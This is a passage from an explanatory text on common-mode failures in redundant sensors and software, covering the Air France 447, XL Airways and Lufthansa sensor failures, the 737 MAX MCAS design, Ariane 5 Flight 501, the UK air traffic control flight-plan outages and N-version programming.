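The probes were also all certified to a standard that covered supercooled water, which stays liquid below its freezing point, at altitudes up to 30,000 feet and temperatures down to −40 °C. The standard did not cover ice crystals. Airbus added 16 tests to the ten that covered the standard, and some of the added tests used crystals with an assumed diameter of one millimetre. But scientists knew little about the size of crystals in high clouds, and no wind tunnel could reproduce every condition an airliner might meet.

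### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals probably blocked its probes. BEA reconstructed the failures from the flight recorder and the memories of the autopilot computers:

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Between 2:10:03.5 and 2:10:05 | The speed from unit 2 fell |
| 2:10:04 to 2:10:05 | The speed from unit 1 fell for less than a second. The autopilot disconnected and the normal flight protections dropped out |
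| 2:10:07 to 2:10:10 | The speed from unit 3 fell, and automatic thrust control disconnected |
| About 2:10:08 | The speed from unit 1 fell again |
| 2:10:14 | The speed from unit 3 fell again |

The A330's primary computers use the median for airspeed, as for most measurements, and reject an outlier. If the two remaining speeds then disagree, the computers reject both and change to a simpler control law without the normal protections.

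They also make the same change if the selected speed falls by more than 30 knots in one second, far faster than an airliner in cruise can slow down. Airbus included this check to detect when several probes are blocked at once, and it was the check that triggered the change on Flight 447.

Suppose all three probes read 275 knots and probe 2 drops to 100. The median is still 275. If probe 1 then drops to 60, the median falls by 175 knots to 100, which triggers the check. Probe 3 still gives the right speed, but the computers cannot identify it as the healthy one.

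The Flight Safety Foundation describes the system as "reacting as designed" when it rejected the air data. The monitoring detected the problem within about a second, but it could not restore a reliable speed reading, and the third probe failed about two seconds later.

The speed on the left display was wrong for 29 seconds, on the standby instrument for 54 seconds and on the right display for at most 61 seconds. All three agreed again about a minute after the autopilot disconnected, but the aircraft stayed in the simpler control law for the rest of the flight.

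The sensor failure did not by itself make the aircraft uncontrollable. In BEA's simulation without the pilot's inputs, the aircraft rolled gradually to the left, with only small changes in pitch and altitude. On the actual flight, nose-up inputs stalled the aircraft, and the crew did not recover. It hit the sea at 2:14:28, killing all 228 people on board. In May 2026, a French appeal court ruled against Airbus and Air France, both of which a lower court had acquitted in 2023.

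The blocked pitot probes also interfered with the stall warning, even though that warning relied on separate angle-of-attack vanes. The angle that triggers the warning depends on the Mach number. When all three measured Mach numbers were too low, the trigger angle jumped to about ten degrees, which probably cut off an early warning.

The link between the two kinds of sensor caused another problem during the stall, after the ice had cleared. The measured speeds fell below 60 knots because of the aircraft's extreme angle to the airflow. The software treats the vane readings as invalid below that speed, so the stall warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

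### Earlier incidents and the replacement probes

Between February 2005 and March 2009, ten airlines told Airbus about 16 incidents in which ice or water might have blocked at least two pitot probes on an A330 or A340 in cruise. Nine happened in 2008 and three in early 2009. Airbus classified the failure as "major", the second-lowest of four severity levels, because it assumed that trained crews would recognise the problem and follow a procedure that included setting a known combination of pitch and engine thrust.

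BEA examined 13 such events for which it had crew reports and flight data. In one, the indicated speed was continuously wrong for three minutes and 20 seconds. All 13 crews kept control, but there was no sign in the records that any of them had followed the procedure. The safe outcomes had made the procedure seem a more dependable backup than it was.

Air France began replacing its Thales probes with a newer Thales model on 27 April 2009. It modified the first aircraft on 30 May, two days before the accident, and finished the fleet by 11 June. EASA later banned the older model from A330s and A340s and allowed at most one newer Thales probe on each aircraft. The others had to come from Goodrich, a rival manufacturer. Air France fitted Goodrich probes in two of the three positions in August 2009 and in the third early in 2010.

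### When the failed sensors agree

Blocked pitot probes often disagree because each one collects and loses ice at its own rate, but not always. In two of the 13 events that BEA studied, the crew re-engaged the autopilot while two speeds agreed but were both wrong. An autopilot using a falsely low speed may move the control surfaces too far. In December 2010, EASA told crews to wait until the speeds had been consistent with the flight for 30 seconds before re-engaging the autopilot.

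If two vanes freeze during steady flight, both stay at the angle they had when they froze. They may then agree for as long as the ice lasts, so waiting does not help.

This happened to XL Airways Germany Flight 888T on 27 November 2008. The flight, from Perpignan in southern France, was meant to check the systems of a leased A320 before the airline returned it to Air New Zealand. Technicians had rinsed the aircraft without properly protecting its sensors, according to AINonline's *A320 Accident Crew Did Not Notice Jammed AOA Probes* (2010). The Flight Safety Foundation reports that they rinsed it three days before the flight, and that angle-of-attack vanes 1 and 2 stopped moving soon after the aircraft reached 32,000 feet, when the water inside them froze.

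On approach to Perpignan, the crew slowed the aircraft to test the computers' stall protection. The accident summary *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008* explains that the protection did not act at the expected speed because two of the three sensors were stuck. The aircraft stalled and crashed into the Mediterranean, killing all seven people on board.

BEA's *Hands across the sea* (2011) states that the crew was demonstrating the protection rather than checking it. A crew checking a protection has to allow for the protection failing and leave enough height to recover.

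The same kind of failure had the opposite effect on Lufthansa Flight 1829, an A321 flying from Bilbao to Munich on 5 November 2014. Two of its vanes froze at nearly the same angle during the climb, so the computers rejected the correct reading from the third and commanded the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew stopped the descent by holding the sidestick back.

The following angles are illustrative, but they show how the same pair of frozen vanes can cause either accident:

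| | XL Airways: slow flight | Lufthansa: fast climb |
|---|---|---|
| Vane 1, frozen | 4.0° | 4.0° |
| Vane 2, frozen | 4.2° | 4.2° |
| Vane 3, correct | 16° | 2.5° |
| Median | 4.2° | 4.0° |
| Angle at which the protection acts | 12° | 3.8° |
| Result | No protection, although the aircraft is stalling | Nose-down command, although the aircraft is flying safely |

The protection acted at a smaller angle in the Lufthansa case because a wing reaches its limit at a lower angle of attack when the Mach number is high. As the aircraft accelerated in the climb, that limit fell below the frozen reading.

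Lowering the nose would normally reduce the measured angle and end the command. With the vanes frozen, the reading stayed the same and the command continued. A descent could also increase the Mach number, lowering the limit further. EASA warned in December 2014 that, in the worst case, even pulling the sidestick fully back might not stop the nose from dropping.

The emergency procedure was to switch off two of the three air data units, which was safer than using all three when the majority were wrong. The computers then lacked the data they needed for the protection, so they changed to a simpler control law and the pilots regained normal authority over the elevators.

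Airbus did not use the median of the A330's angle-of-attack readings because it had recognised that two vanes could give the same wrong reading. The method it used instead allowed the Qantas Flight 72 dive.

### Different makes of sensor

Fitting probes from different manufacturers can help, but on an aircraft with two Goodrich probes and one Thales probe, a weakness in the Goodrich design can still produce a wrong majority. All three probes would have to be of different makes to ensure that a weakness in one make could not produce a wrong median by itself.

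Mixing makes of probe may not be worthwhile if one make is much better. Suppose that a dense ice cloud blocks every Goodrich probe on one encounter in 100, and every Thales probe on one in ten. Replacing one of three Goodrich probes with a Thales probe would still leave the two Goodrich probes, which form the majority, blocked once in 100 encounters. The Thales probe might reveal a disagreement, but it would also be wrong more often. These rates are invented, but they show why Air France could reasonably choose three identical probes after deciding that the Goodrich model was better.

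Using sensors of different makes would also have offered little protection against the rinsing at Perpignan, since water can enter more than one design. Covering the sensors during the rinsing would have kept water out of all of them at very little expense.

### Estimating speed and angle from other data

A measurement that uses a different physical principle avoids some of these shared causes. In level flight, the wings' lift equals the aircraft's weight, and BEA gives the relationship as

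weight = *K* × static pressure × lift coefficient × *M*²,

where *K* is a constant for the aircraft. The lift coefficient depends mainly on the angle of attack, so a computer can estimate the Mach number from the vanes, the weight and the static pressure without using a pitot probe. The Boeing 787 and some Airbus models can show pilots a backup speed that uses angle of attack in this way.

The estimate is less precise at high altitude. In cruise, an error of one degree in the measured angle of attack shifts the estimated indicated airspeed by about 25 knots, compared with 5 knots during take-off or approach. The method also fails if ice has disabled the vanes as well as the probes.

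Another method calculates airspeed from wind and ground speed, which inertial sensors or satellite navigation can supply. An aircraft with a ground speed of 431 knots and a 30-knot headwind has a true airspeed of 461 knots. The BEA reconstructed Flight 447's Mach number from ground speed, wind and temperature, and the result matched the recorded values well.

In flight, the computer would have to use a wind measurement from before the failure, because a blocked probe also corrupts the calculated wind. If the headwind then increased by 20 knots, the airspeed estimate would be 20 knots too low. The estimate would still be accurate enough to reject a reading of 60 knots when the true speed is 275 knots, but not to choose between two probes that differ by 10 knots.

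A computer can check the vanes in a similar way. With the wings level and no vertical wind, the angle of attack is the angle between the direction the nose points and the direction the aircraft is moving. An aircraft flying level with its nose 16 degrees up has an angle of attack of about 16 degrees, so a vane frozen at 4 degrees is clearly wrong.

Vertical gusts limit this check. Air rising at five metres per second changes the angle of attack by about five degrees at 107 knots and by about 1.2 degrees at Mach 0.8. In the illustrative XL Airways case, the vanes are wrong by nearly 12 degrees, so the check could detect the fault even in a gust of that strength. In the Lufthansa case, they are wrong by only about 1.6 degrees, so the computer would need to average the estimate over a longer period to distinguish a frozen vane from rough air.

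## One sensor for one function: MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack vanes and two flight control computers, but MCAS, a function that could push the nose down, used only one of each at a time. One faulty vane was therefore enough to trigger it, whereas on the Airbus aircraft two vanes had to freeze together before the computers accepted a wrong angle of attack. Wrong readings from a single vane triggered MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

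Certification rules require the control column to become steadily harder to pull as the wing approaches a stall. The 737 MAX's larger engines weakened this effect, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to restore it. MCAS worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up. If the angle of attack became too large, it lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small adjustable wing at the tail.

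### A spare vane that MCAS ignored

The left vane supplied the left computer and the right vane supplied the right, according to the KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of Indonesia's accident investigators. Both computers contained MCAS, but it was active only in the master. The left computer became master when the aircraft powered up, and the two then alternated from flight to flight. A faulty left vane could therefore trigger MCAS on one flight and have no effect on it on the next. Because MCAS depended on a single vane on any given flight, the second vane did not reduce the risk.

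The aircraft compared the readings of the two vanes only to display a cockpit message, "AOA DISAGREE", when they differed by at least 10 degrees for 10 seconds. MCAS did not use the result. The message did not work on most aircraft because the display software had mistakenly linked it to an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which only about 20 per cent of airlines had chosen. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety and scheduled the correction for 2020. Even where the message worked, its checklist contained no action for the crew to take.

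MCAS was also hard to stop. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped the stabiliser from moving nose-down. MCAS had to move it nose-down while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled that protection whenever MCAS was active. The pilots could still interrupt MCAS with the electric trim switches, but this reset it. If the angle-of-attack reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

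Boeing had assumed that pilots would use the switches to undo the whole movement. Suppose MCAS moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees nose-down each time and the pilot reverses only two degrees. Each cycle then leaves the stabiliser half a degree further nose-down, which adds up to three degrees after six cycles.

### Why the rules allowed a single sensor

Boeing classified an erroneous MCAS activation as "major", the same severity that Airbus had assigned to blocked pitot probes. Regulators' guidance allows a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one. The rule that no single fault may cause a failure applies only to catastrophic failures. One angle-of-attack vane could therefore satisfy the requirements if it was reliable enough.

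The "major" classification depended on how quickly pilots would respond. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* says that Boeing followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds, and did not examine repeated erroneous activations. KNKT concluded that the assumptions about the crew's response were incorrect and did not fit the classification.

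In effect, Boeing used the pilots as the second channel. It expected them to correct a false activation, so it rated the failure as only major, which meant that MCAS did not need a second sensor. But the pilots were not independent of the sensor, because a faulty vane also made it harder for them to respond. It could trigger the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and make the airspeed and altitude displays on the two sides of the cockpit disagree. According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), the many alerts increased the crews' workload in both accidents and made it harder for them to identify the cause.

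The consequences of a false activation also grew during development. Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. That version could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and it required both a high angle of attack and a high g-force, which a separate sensor measured. Flight tests showed that the aircraft needed similar help at lower speeds. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about a seventh of the stabiliser's full range. It also removed the g-force condition, because an aircraft can approach a stall at low speed without a high g-force. A single failed sensor could now cause a false activation that moved the stabiliser four times as far, but Boeing kept the "major" classification.

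The regulators did not examine these changes together. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and other countries' aviation authorities, published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Reuters quotes its finding that the certification documents did not evaluate MCAS "as a complete and integrated function". AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) says the panel also found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's proposed certification work properly. EASA says Boeing did not adequately identify MCAS to it as new or critical.

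The US House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by its majority staff, reached similar conclusions. According to Business Jet Traveler, the report criticises production pressure, weak FAA oversight and Boeing's assumptions about pilot response times. EASA's review supports the criticism of Boeing's methods, finding that weaknesses in the safety assessment had prevented Boeing from identifying the risk of relying on one vane and that similar problems affected its work on other systems.

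### Lion Air Flight 610 and the flight before it

Mechanics replaced the Lion Air aircraft's left vane unit shortly before the accident, after faults appeared in the captain's airspeed and altitude displays. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that the replacement was not properly calibrated. It read about 21 degrees too high.

The fault first triggered MCAS on 28 October 2018, on a flight from Denpasar to Jakarta. The stick shaker started just after take-off and continued for about 96 minutes, until landing. The captain worked out that his display was wrong and gave control to the first officer. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit warned them that the aircraft was diving. After three automatic nose-down movements, the captain switched off power to the stabiliser's electric motor. When he restored it a few minutes later,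 the movements began again almost immediately, so he switched it off for the rest of the flight.

After landing, the captain reported the airspeed and altitude disagreements, but he did not tell the engineer about the stick shaker or that he had switched off the stabiliser motor. A different crew flew the aircraft out of Jakarta the next morning with the faulty vane still installed.

On Flight 610, the captain countered the nose-down movements more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short to cancel them. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea about 12 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The right-hand vane worked throughout the flight. The two vanes' readings differed by about twice the limit for the AOA DISAGREE message, but the message worked only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which Lion Air had not bought.

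### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

On 10 March 2019, the left and right vanes on Flight 302 gave normal readings during the take-off roll. Shortly after lift-off, the left reading jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right read 15.3. The flight recorder registered four automatic nose-down commands, three of which moved the stabiliser. The crew switched off the stabiliser motor, as the checklist required, but could not correct the stabiliser's position by hand. All 157 people on board died.

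Investigators disagree about why the left vane failed and whether the crew could have saved the aircraft. Ethiopia's investigators attributed the false reading to a defective sensor and suggested that the aircraft was unrecoverable. The NTSB accepts that MCAS contributed to the accident. But FlightGlobal reports that the agency argues an object, most likely a bird, broke off the vane, and that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. In BEA (2023), the French investigators also accept that MCAS contributed and refer to the vane's "rupture", but they wanted a fuller analysis of the crew's actions before MCAS activated.

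The NTSB also disputes the Ethiopian finding that crews lacked documentation about MCAS, noting that Boeing had sent operators information four months earlier. Boeing's bulletin after the Lion Air crash warned of unwanted nose-down trim and referred pilots to the existing checklist, but EASA concluded that crews were still not adequately trained on how MCAS behaved.

Comparison with the right vane could have exposed the wrong reading whether the left sensor was defective or broken, so the cause does not affect the case against using a single vane. The NTSB's argument about recovery matters more, because Boeing's classification relied on pilots being able to recover. The Denpasar crew regained control after a false activation, although they faced different conditions. Even if recovery was possible on Flight 302, crews would not necessarily manage it reliably. Only one of the three crews known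 to have faced a false activation from a faulty vane landed safely.

### Comparing the vanes

FAA (2021) lists the use of a single angle-of-attack sensor as the first safety issue in its review of the MAX and the repeated MCAS commands as the second. Boeing's new software addresses both. It compares the readings from the two sensors and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. If the readings agree, MCAS can act only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and the pilots can always overcome its effect by pulling on the control column.

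The new software would have disabled MCAS on both accident flights, because the readings from the two angle-of-attack vanes differed by about 21 degrees on one flight and 59 on the other. Comparing the vanes makes MCAS fail-passive, meaning that it shuts off when their readings differ too much. To be fail-operational, and so keep working after a vane fails, it would need a third source or another way to identify the faulty vane.

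Two vanes are enough because the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS. EASA's flight tests confirmed that the MAX needs MCAS to comply fully with the certification rules but remains stable and can land safely without it. The original design therefore exposed the aircraft to the risk of a dangerous false activation to keep a function it could safely lose.

The beta-factor model shows what the comparison gains and costs. Suppose each vane gives a falsely high reading once in 100,000 hours, and 5 per cent of those failures have a cause that affects both vanes:

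| | One vane | Two vanes compared |
|---|---|---|
| False activation of MCAS | Once in 100,000 hours | At most once in 2 million hours |
| Loss of MCAS because the vanes disagree | Never | About once in 53,000 hours |

False activations become at least 20 times rarer, but MCAS now switches off whenever either vane fails alone. The actual rate of false activation would be lower than once in 2 million hours if some shared failures left the vanes more than 5.5 degrees apart. But two vanes with the same calibration error would still give matching readings, so Boeing also had to limit a false activation to one recoverable movement, which is much less dangerous than a series of them.

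EASA also looked for other faults that could move the stabiliser without a command. In its common-mode analysis, it found that damage to one bundle of wires carrying both command and power signals from the cockpit could cause this movement even if the vanes and MCAS worked correctly. Boeing had to separate the wires before the aircraft could return to service.

### A third source of data

A faulty vane can still trigger the stick shaker or corrupt the airspeed and altitude displays when MCAS is disabled. EASA therefore asked Boeing to consider adding a third physical sensor. FlightGlobal reports that Boeing studied the feasibility and decided against it. The 737 sends each vane's signal to separate computers instead of collecting them in one place, so adding a third would have required extensive engineering work. EASA acknowledged that it had "no formal requirement" for a third sensor.

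Another way to check the vanes is to calculate the expected angle of attack from other flight data. EASA and Boeing agreed on an "AOA Integrity Enhancement", which Boeing would introduce on the 737-10 and later fit to the other MAX models. The US Congress required a similar improvement, a "synthetic enhanced angle of attack system" or an equivalent, as well as a way for pilots to silence stall and overspeed warnings, according to the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025).

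Accounts differ on whether Boeing's system provides a third angle-of-attack value. Up in the Sky's *‘Nieuw’ vliegtuig Boeing mag nu officieel de lucht in* (2026), a Dutch news report, states that the system calculates an additional, virtual one. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes five software monitors that check whether each vane behaves as expected, but does not mention a third value for voting. Boeing's description is the better guide because it is more detailed and comes from the engineers who designed the system.

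One monitor checks that the vane briefly turns to a high angle as the aircraft lifts off. Another checks that the vane returns to near zero once the aircraft has gained enough speed, which should reveal an error like the one on Lion Air 610. A third checks for a very high reading together with a loss of current to the vane's heater, which can happen when a bird hits the vane.

These checks can identify the faulty vane, whereas a comparison between the two vanes cannot. The software then blocks that vane's data or substitutes a default value, and the pilots see an "AOA FAIL" message that identifies the failed vane as left or right. The checks can also detect two vanes that are wrong in the same way, if the vanes do not behave as expected. Two vanes that froze at a plausible angle later in the flight might still pass these three checks.

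Boeing searched several million flight records from the MAX and the previous generation of 737s, and says the new monitors would have caught every vane failure it found. This is good evidence that the monitors catch known kinds of failure, but weaker evidence that they would catch new ones. It also does not show how often the monitors would reject a healthy vane.

The FAA certified the 737-10 on 20 October 2026, according to CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026). Under the law, any new MAX that receives its airworthiness certificate from October 2027 must have the improvements. AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* gives October 2029 as the deadline for aircraft already in service. Until then, airlines may keep flying those aircraft with the two-vane comparison but without the new monitors.

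## Identical software in primary and backup

Many control systems run one computer and keep an identical one ready to take over. This works well when the first computer's hardware fails, but not when its program contains a mistake. The backup will repeat the failure if it has the same input and the same stored state, which is the data left in memory from earlier work.

Designers often give the backup the same stored state as the active computer on purpose. In hot standby, the backup runs alongside the active computer and processes the same data, so that it can take over without a pause. Because both run the same software, a fault that causes an error in one also causes it in the other at almost the same moment.

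### Ariane 5 Flight 501

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up over French Guiana on 4 June 1996, 39 seconds after the command to ignite its main engine. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the two inertial reference units, which measured the rocket's attitude and motion. They had identical hardware and software. If the active unit failed, the main computer would switch to the other, which was in hot standby.

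The units' program calculated a value related to horizontal velocity as a 64-bit number and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The program came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, on which the value never grew that large, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the conversion failed in the standby unit, which shut down. The active unit failed in the same way about 0.05 seconds later.

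The main computer had no working unit to switch to. It continued to read the active unit's output, which now contained diagnostic data about the error, and interpreted it as flight data. It then swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from the airflow, and the aerodynamic loads tore it apart.

The failed calculation belonged to a routine that aligned the units before launch and had no use in flight. On Ariane 4 the routine kept running after lift-off so that engineers could quickly restart a countdown that had stopped in its last seconds, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need this feature but kept it to keep its software in common with Ariane 4's. The routine had about ten seconds left to run when it caused both units to fail.

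Engineers had looked for errors of this kind and found seven variables that might cause one. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to limit the processor's workload, reasoning that those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against trajectory data, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification.

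That specification also required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The board attributes the rule to a culture of addressing only random hardware failures. The rule makes sense for those failures, because a broken processor may send bad data and the other unit is very unlikely to break at the same time. But on Flight 501 both units were healthy, and a design mistake that stopped one was almost certain to stop the other. A third or fourth copy would have stopped too.

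Each added check that can shut down a unit makes a broken unit less likely to send wrong data. It also adds another way for a mistake in the shared program, or in the check itself, to shut down every unit at once.

The project's system simulations included equipment failures and recovery from them, but engineers used software models in place of the real inertial units. These simulations could test how the main computer responded to a failed unit, but they did not run the program that would later stop both units. The board concluded that a ground test feeding Ariane 5's predicted trajectory to a real unit would have exposed the fault.

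### One flight plan, two shutdowns

On 28 August 2023, a single flight plan stopped both computer systems that processed flight plans for UK air traffic control. NERL, the company that manages the country's en-route traffic, kept the systems in separate rooms with separate power supplies and data feeds, but they ran the same software on the same type of hardware. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), by a panel that the Civil Aviation Authority appointed, reconstructs what happened.

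The plan, for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, complied with international rules. Before it reached NERL, a European system had added waypoints, the named positions that define a route. NERL's software had to find where the flight would enter and leave UK airspace. It found the entry point, then looked for an exit point that also appeared in the airline's original plan. It correctly rejected two candidates that the European system had added. The next was Deauville in northern France, coded DVL. The original plan also contained DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota.

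The software had therefore placed the flight's exit from UK airspace long before its entry. It treated the data as corrupt, and the primary system disconnected itself so that it could not pass errors to controllers. The secondary system took over, received the same plan and disconnected itself too. Both had stopped within about 20 seconds of receiving the plan.

Restarting them did not help, because the message system that supplied the plans removed each one from its queue only after successful processing. The plan that had stopped the software therefore stayed at the front, and whenever engineers restored the connection, it arrived and stopped the software again. This continued for about four hours, until engineers from the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, worked out that the plan had to go into a different queue.

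Meanwhile, staff entered flight data by hand. They could process about 60 plans an hour, compared with the usual 800 or so in a busy period, and NERL had to restrict flights. The disruption affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million. The failure did not directly cause any safety incidents.

NERL and the manufacturer argued that nobody could reasonably have found the fault beforehand, because it required an unusual combination of conditions and the software had already processed more than 15 million plans without failing. According to the news site btw.media, the combination also did not occur in more than 400,000 test plans. But NERL's design document had required the software to handle duplicate waypoints, and the programmers had missed the necessary logic.

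The clean record was also weaker evidence than it sounds. If failures occur at random among plans, seeing none in 15 million is consistent with a rate as high as one in five million. At the system's average workload since it entered service in 2018, that rate would produce a failure every year and a half to two years.

The same kind of double shutdown had already happened at NATS, NERL's parent organisation, in a different system. Walmsley, Anderson and colleagues (2015) explain in *NATS System Failure 12 December 2014* that a server supplying data to controllers could handle 193 controller and supervisor positions, but one check in its software used a limit of 151, which applied to civil positions alone. The mistake dated from the 1990s. It had no effect until NATS added military positions on 11 December 2014, bringing the number in use to 153. The next day, someone accidentally put a workstation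 into a viewing mode that controllers did not need, which triggered the check. The primary server shut down, and the secondary repeated the command and shut down as well. Walmsley and colleagues note that repeating the command would have been entirely appropriate after a hardware fault.

### The Boeing 787's 248-day counter

A fault on the Boeing 787 depended on how long the equipment had been switched on, rather than on a value or message from outside the program, as in the Ariane and air traffic failures. In a directive in the Federal Register (2015), the FAA warned that a software counter in the control units of the four main generators would overflow after 248 days of continuous power, putting each unit into a failsafe mode. If all four units had been switched on at the same time, they would enter this mode together, and the aircraft would lose all its alternating-current power, possibly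 in flight.

The directive does not describe the counter, but the interval matches a 32-bit counter of hundredths of a second. If one of the 32 bits records whether the number is positive or negative, the counter overflows after 2³¹ counts:

2³¹ ÷ 100 ÷ 86,400 seconds per day = 248.55 days.

Boeing found the problem in laboratory testing. The FAA ordered airlines to switch off the aircraft's electrical power at least every 120 days, which reset the counters. If an airline missed one shutdown, the next would still come at 240 days, just before the overflow. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) later required corrected software in all six generator control units on each aircraft.

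Having four generators protects an aircraft well against a worn bearing or a broken wire, but switching on the whole aircraft at once started the same countdown in all four of their control units.

### When identical copies help

Identical copies protect against hardware faults, and sometimes against software faults. The best-known evidence comes from Gray's *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (1985), a study of failures in more than 2,000 fault-tolerant Tandem computer systems. Gray calculated from component failure rates that the systems had about 50,000 hardware faults in seven months. Fewer than one in a thousand of these faults interrupted service.

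Gray suspected that duplication also helped with most software faults in well-tested products. He distinguished "Bohrbugs", which recur every time a program repeats the same operation, from "Heisenbugs", which usually disappear on a second attempt. For example, a program might fail only if two messages arrive within the same millisecond. When the backup repeats the work, the messages will probably arrive slightly further apart, and the operation will succeed.

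Gray tested this idea by examining the error logs of the spooler, a Tandem program, on several dozen systems. Whenever one copy detected a fault and stopped, another copy retried the operation. Only one of the 132 software faults also stopped the second copy.

This evidence is encouraging but narrow. It comes from one mature program, from which developers had already removed most of the faults that always recur. Gray also cites a study of an IBM operating system in which recovery routines succeeded much less often, 76 per cent of the time.

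The backup also has to repeat the work under slightly different conditions. Gray warned that two processors running the same instructions in lockstep would "fail in exactly the same way", even if the fault was a Heisenbug. He favoured a backup that starts from a clean state, cancels unfinished transactions and reruns them from the original requests.

A bank's computer can usually retry a failed operation or restart, because a payment can wait a few seconds. A rocket's guidance system has much less freedom to do so. On Ariane 5, the conversion would have failed again if retried, since the rocket was still gaining speed, and the inertial units could not restart in flight because recalculating the attitude was too difficult. Retrying did not help with the Los Angeles flight plan either, because every attempt used the same plan.

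Gray lists counter overflow among the faults that a restart normally clears. A restart does clear it in a single 787 control unit, but this helps little if all four units need restarting at once in flight.

### Cheap partial defences

A separately written backup program, like the Space Shuttle's, is not an exact copy of the primary, but the two programs may still fail on the same input. Several cheaper measures also help, but each works only against certain faults.

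Starting the copies at different times protects against faults that depend on how long a program has been running. If one of the 787's control units had started a week after the other three, it would have kept working for a week after they stopped. Staggering can also limit the effects of a mistake during a recovery. In 2014, NATS engineers reloaded flight data into only one of their two servers at first, to leave themselves more options if something went wrong. But staggered starts would not have protected against a bad flight plan waiting in a queue.

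The backup can instead reject an input that has just stopped the primary system. Frequentis Comsoft told the CAA panel that, with hindsight, the design should have prevented the secondary system from receiving the same plan. NERL defended the shutdown, saying the software could not determine whether one plan or many were corrupt. The manufacturer added that later messages may amend earlier ones, so losing a message could corrupt the data that followed.

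These objections are reasonable against silently discarding a plan, but weaker against setting it aside and alerting a person. Staff already corrected small numbers of rejected plans by hand. The software could hold back any amendments to the same flight, and shut down only if several different plans failed in quick succession. The panel also remained convinced that the system should have had a way to quarantine the data. This defence would not have worked on Ariane 5, because a guidance system cannot set aside data about the rocket's own motion.

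The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended that sensors never stop sending their best available data, and that an error stop only the task in which it occurs. On Flight 501, the alignment routine could have stopped while the unit continued to calculate attitude. Repeating the last good value is less useful, because that value soon becomes out of date. If a rocket is turning at one degree per second, an attitude reading held for five seconds is five degrees wrong.

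Saved data lasts longer in air traffic control. When the flight plan systems stopped in 2023, controllers' computers held processed data for the next four hours. However, staff had to enter changes to aircraft speed, route and altitude by hand. NERL estimated that its staff would fall behind after about two hours, so storing more data would not have delayed the flight restrictions.

A simpler fallback avoids the faulty program but needs enough capacity. NERL's manual system could keep data on airborne flights current but could not support a normal day's traffic. The company calculated that about 200 more staff, costing £10.75 million a year, could provide 80 per cent of the automated capacity in the busiest seven months. On cost alone, that would be worthwhile if it prevented a disruption as expensive as the 2023 one every seven to nine years. But NERL also expected more data-entry errors,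 and the panel accepted that neither safety nor cost justified a full manual backup.

NERL uses diverse software for its most safety-critical systems, including radar and radio communication with aircraft. NERL told the panel that the main obstacle to wider use was the cost of development, integration and safety assurance. Neither NERL nor Frequentis Comsoft knew of any air traffic service that used diverse software to process flight plans.

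## Experiments with independently written programs

Identical programs have the same faults. N-version programming is meant to avoid this by having separate teams write a program from one specification. All the versions run on the same inputs, and a voter passes on the majority output. Chen and Avižienis proposed the method in 1978 as a software counterpart to triple modular redundancy.

N-version programming works well only if the versions rarely fail on the same input. Avižienis conjectured that separate teams would seldom make similar errors, and some engineers went further and calculated reliability as if the versions failed independently. On that assumption, a reliable system could be built from versions of fairly ordinary quality. Knight and Leveson, who tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), report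 that someone even suggested buying the programs by mail order from hobbyists.

By then, the Airbus A310 controlled its slats and flaps with two separately written programs, and Swedish State Railways used a similar pair for signals around Gothenburg. Both systems stopped safely if their programs disagreed, so the danger was that the programs would agree on a wrong output. Earlier experiments could not show how often this happened. In two of them, researchers had counted an output as correct whenever both programs produced it, so they missed cases where both made the same error.

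### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

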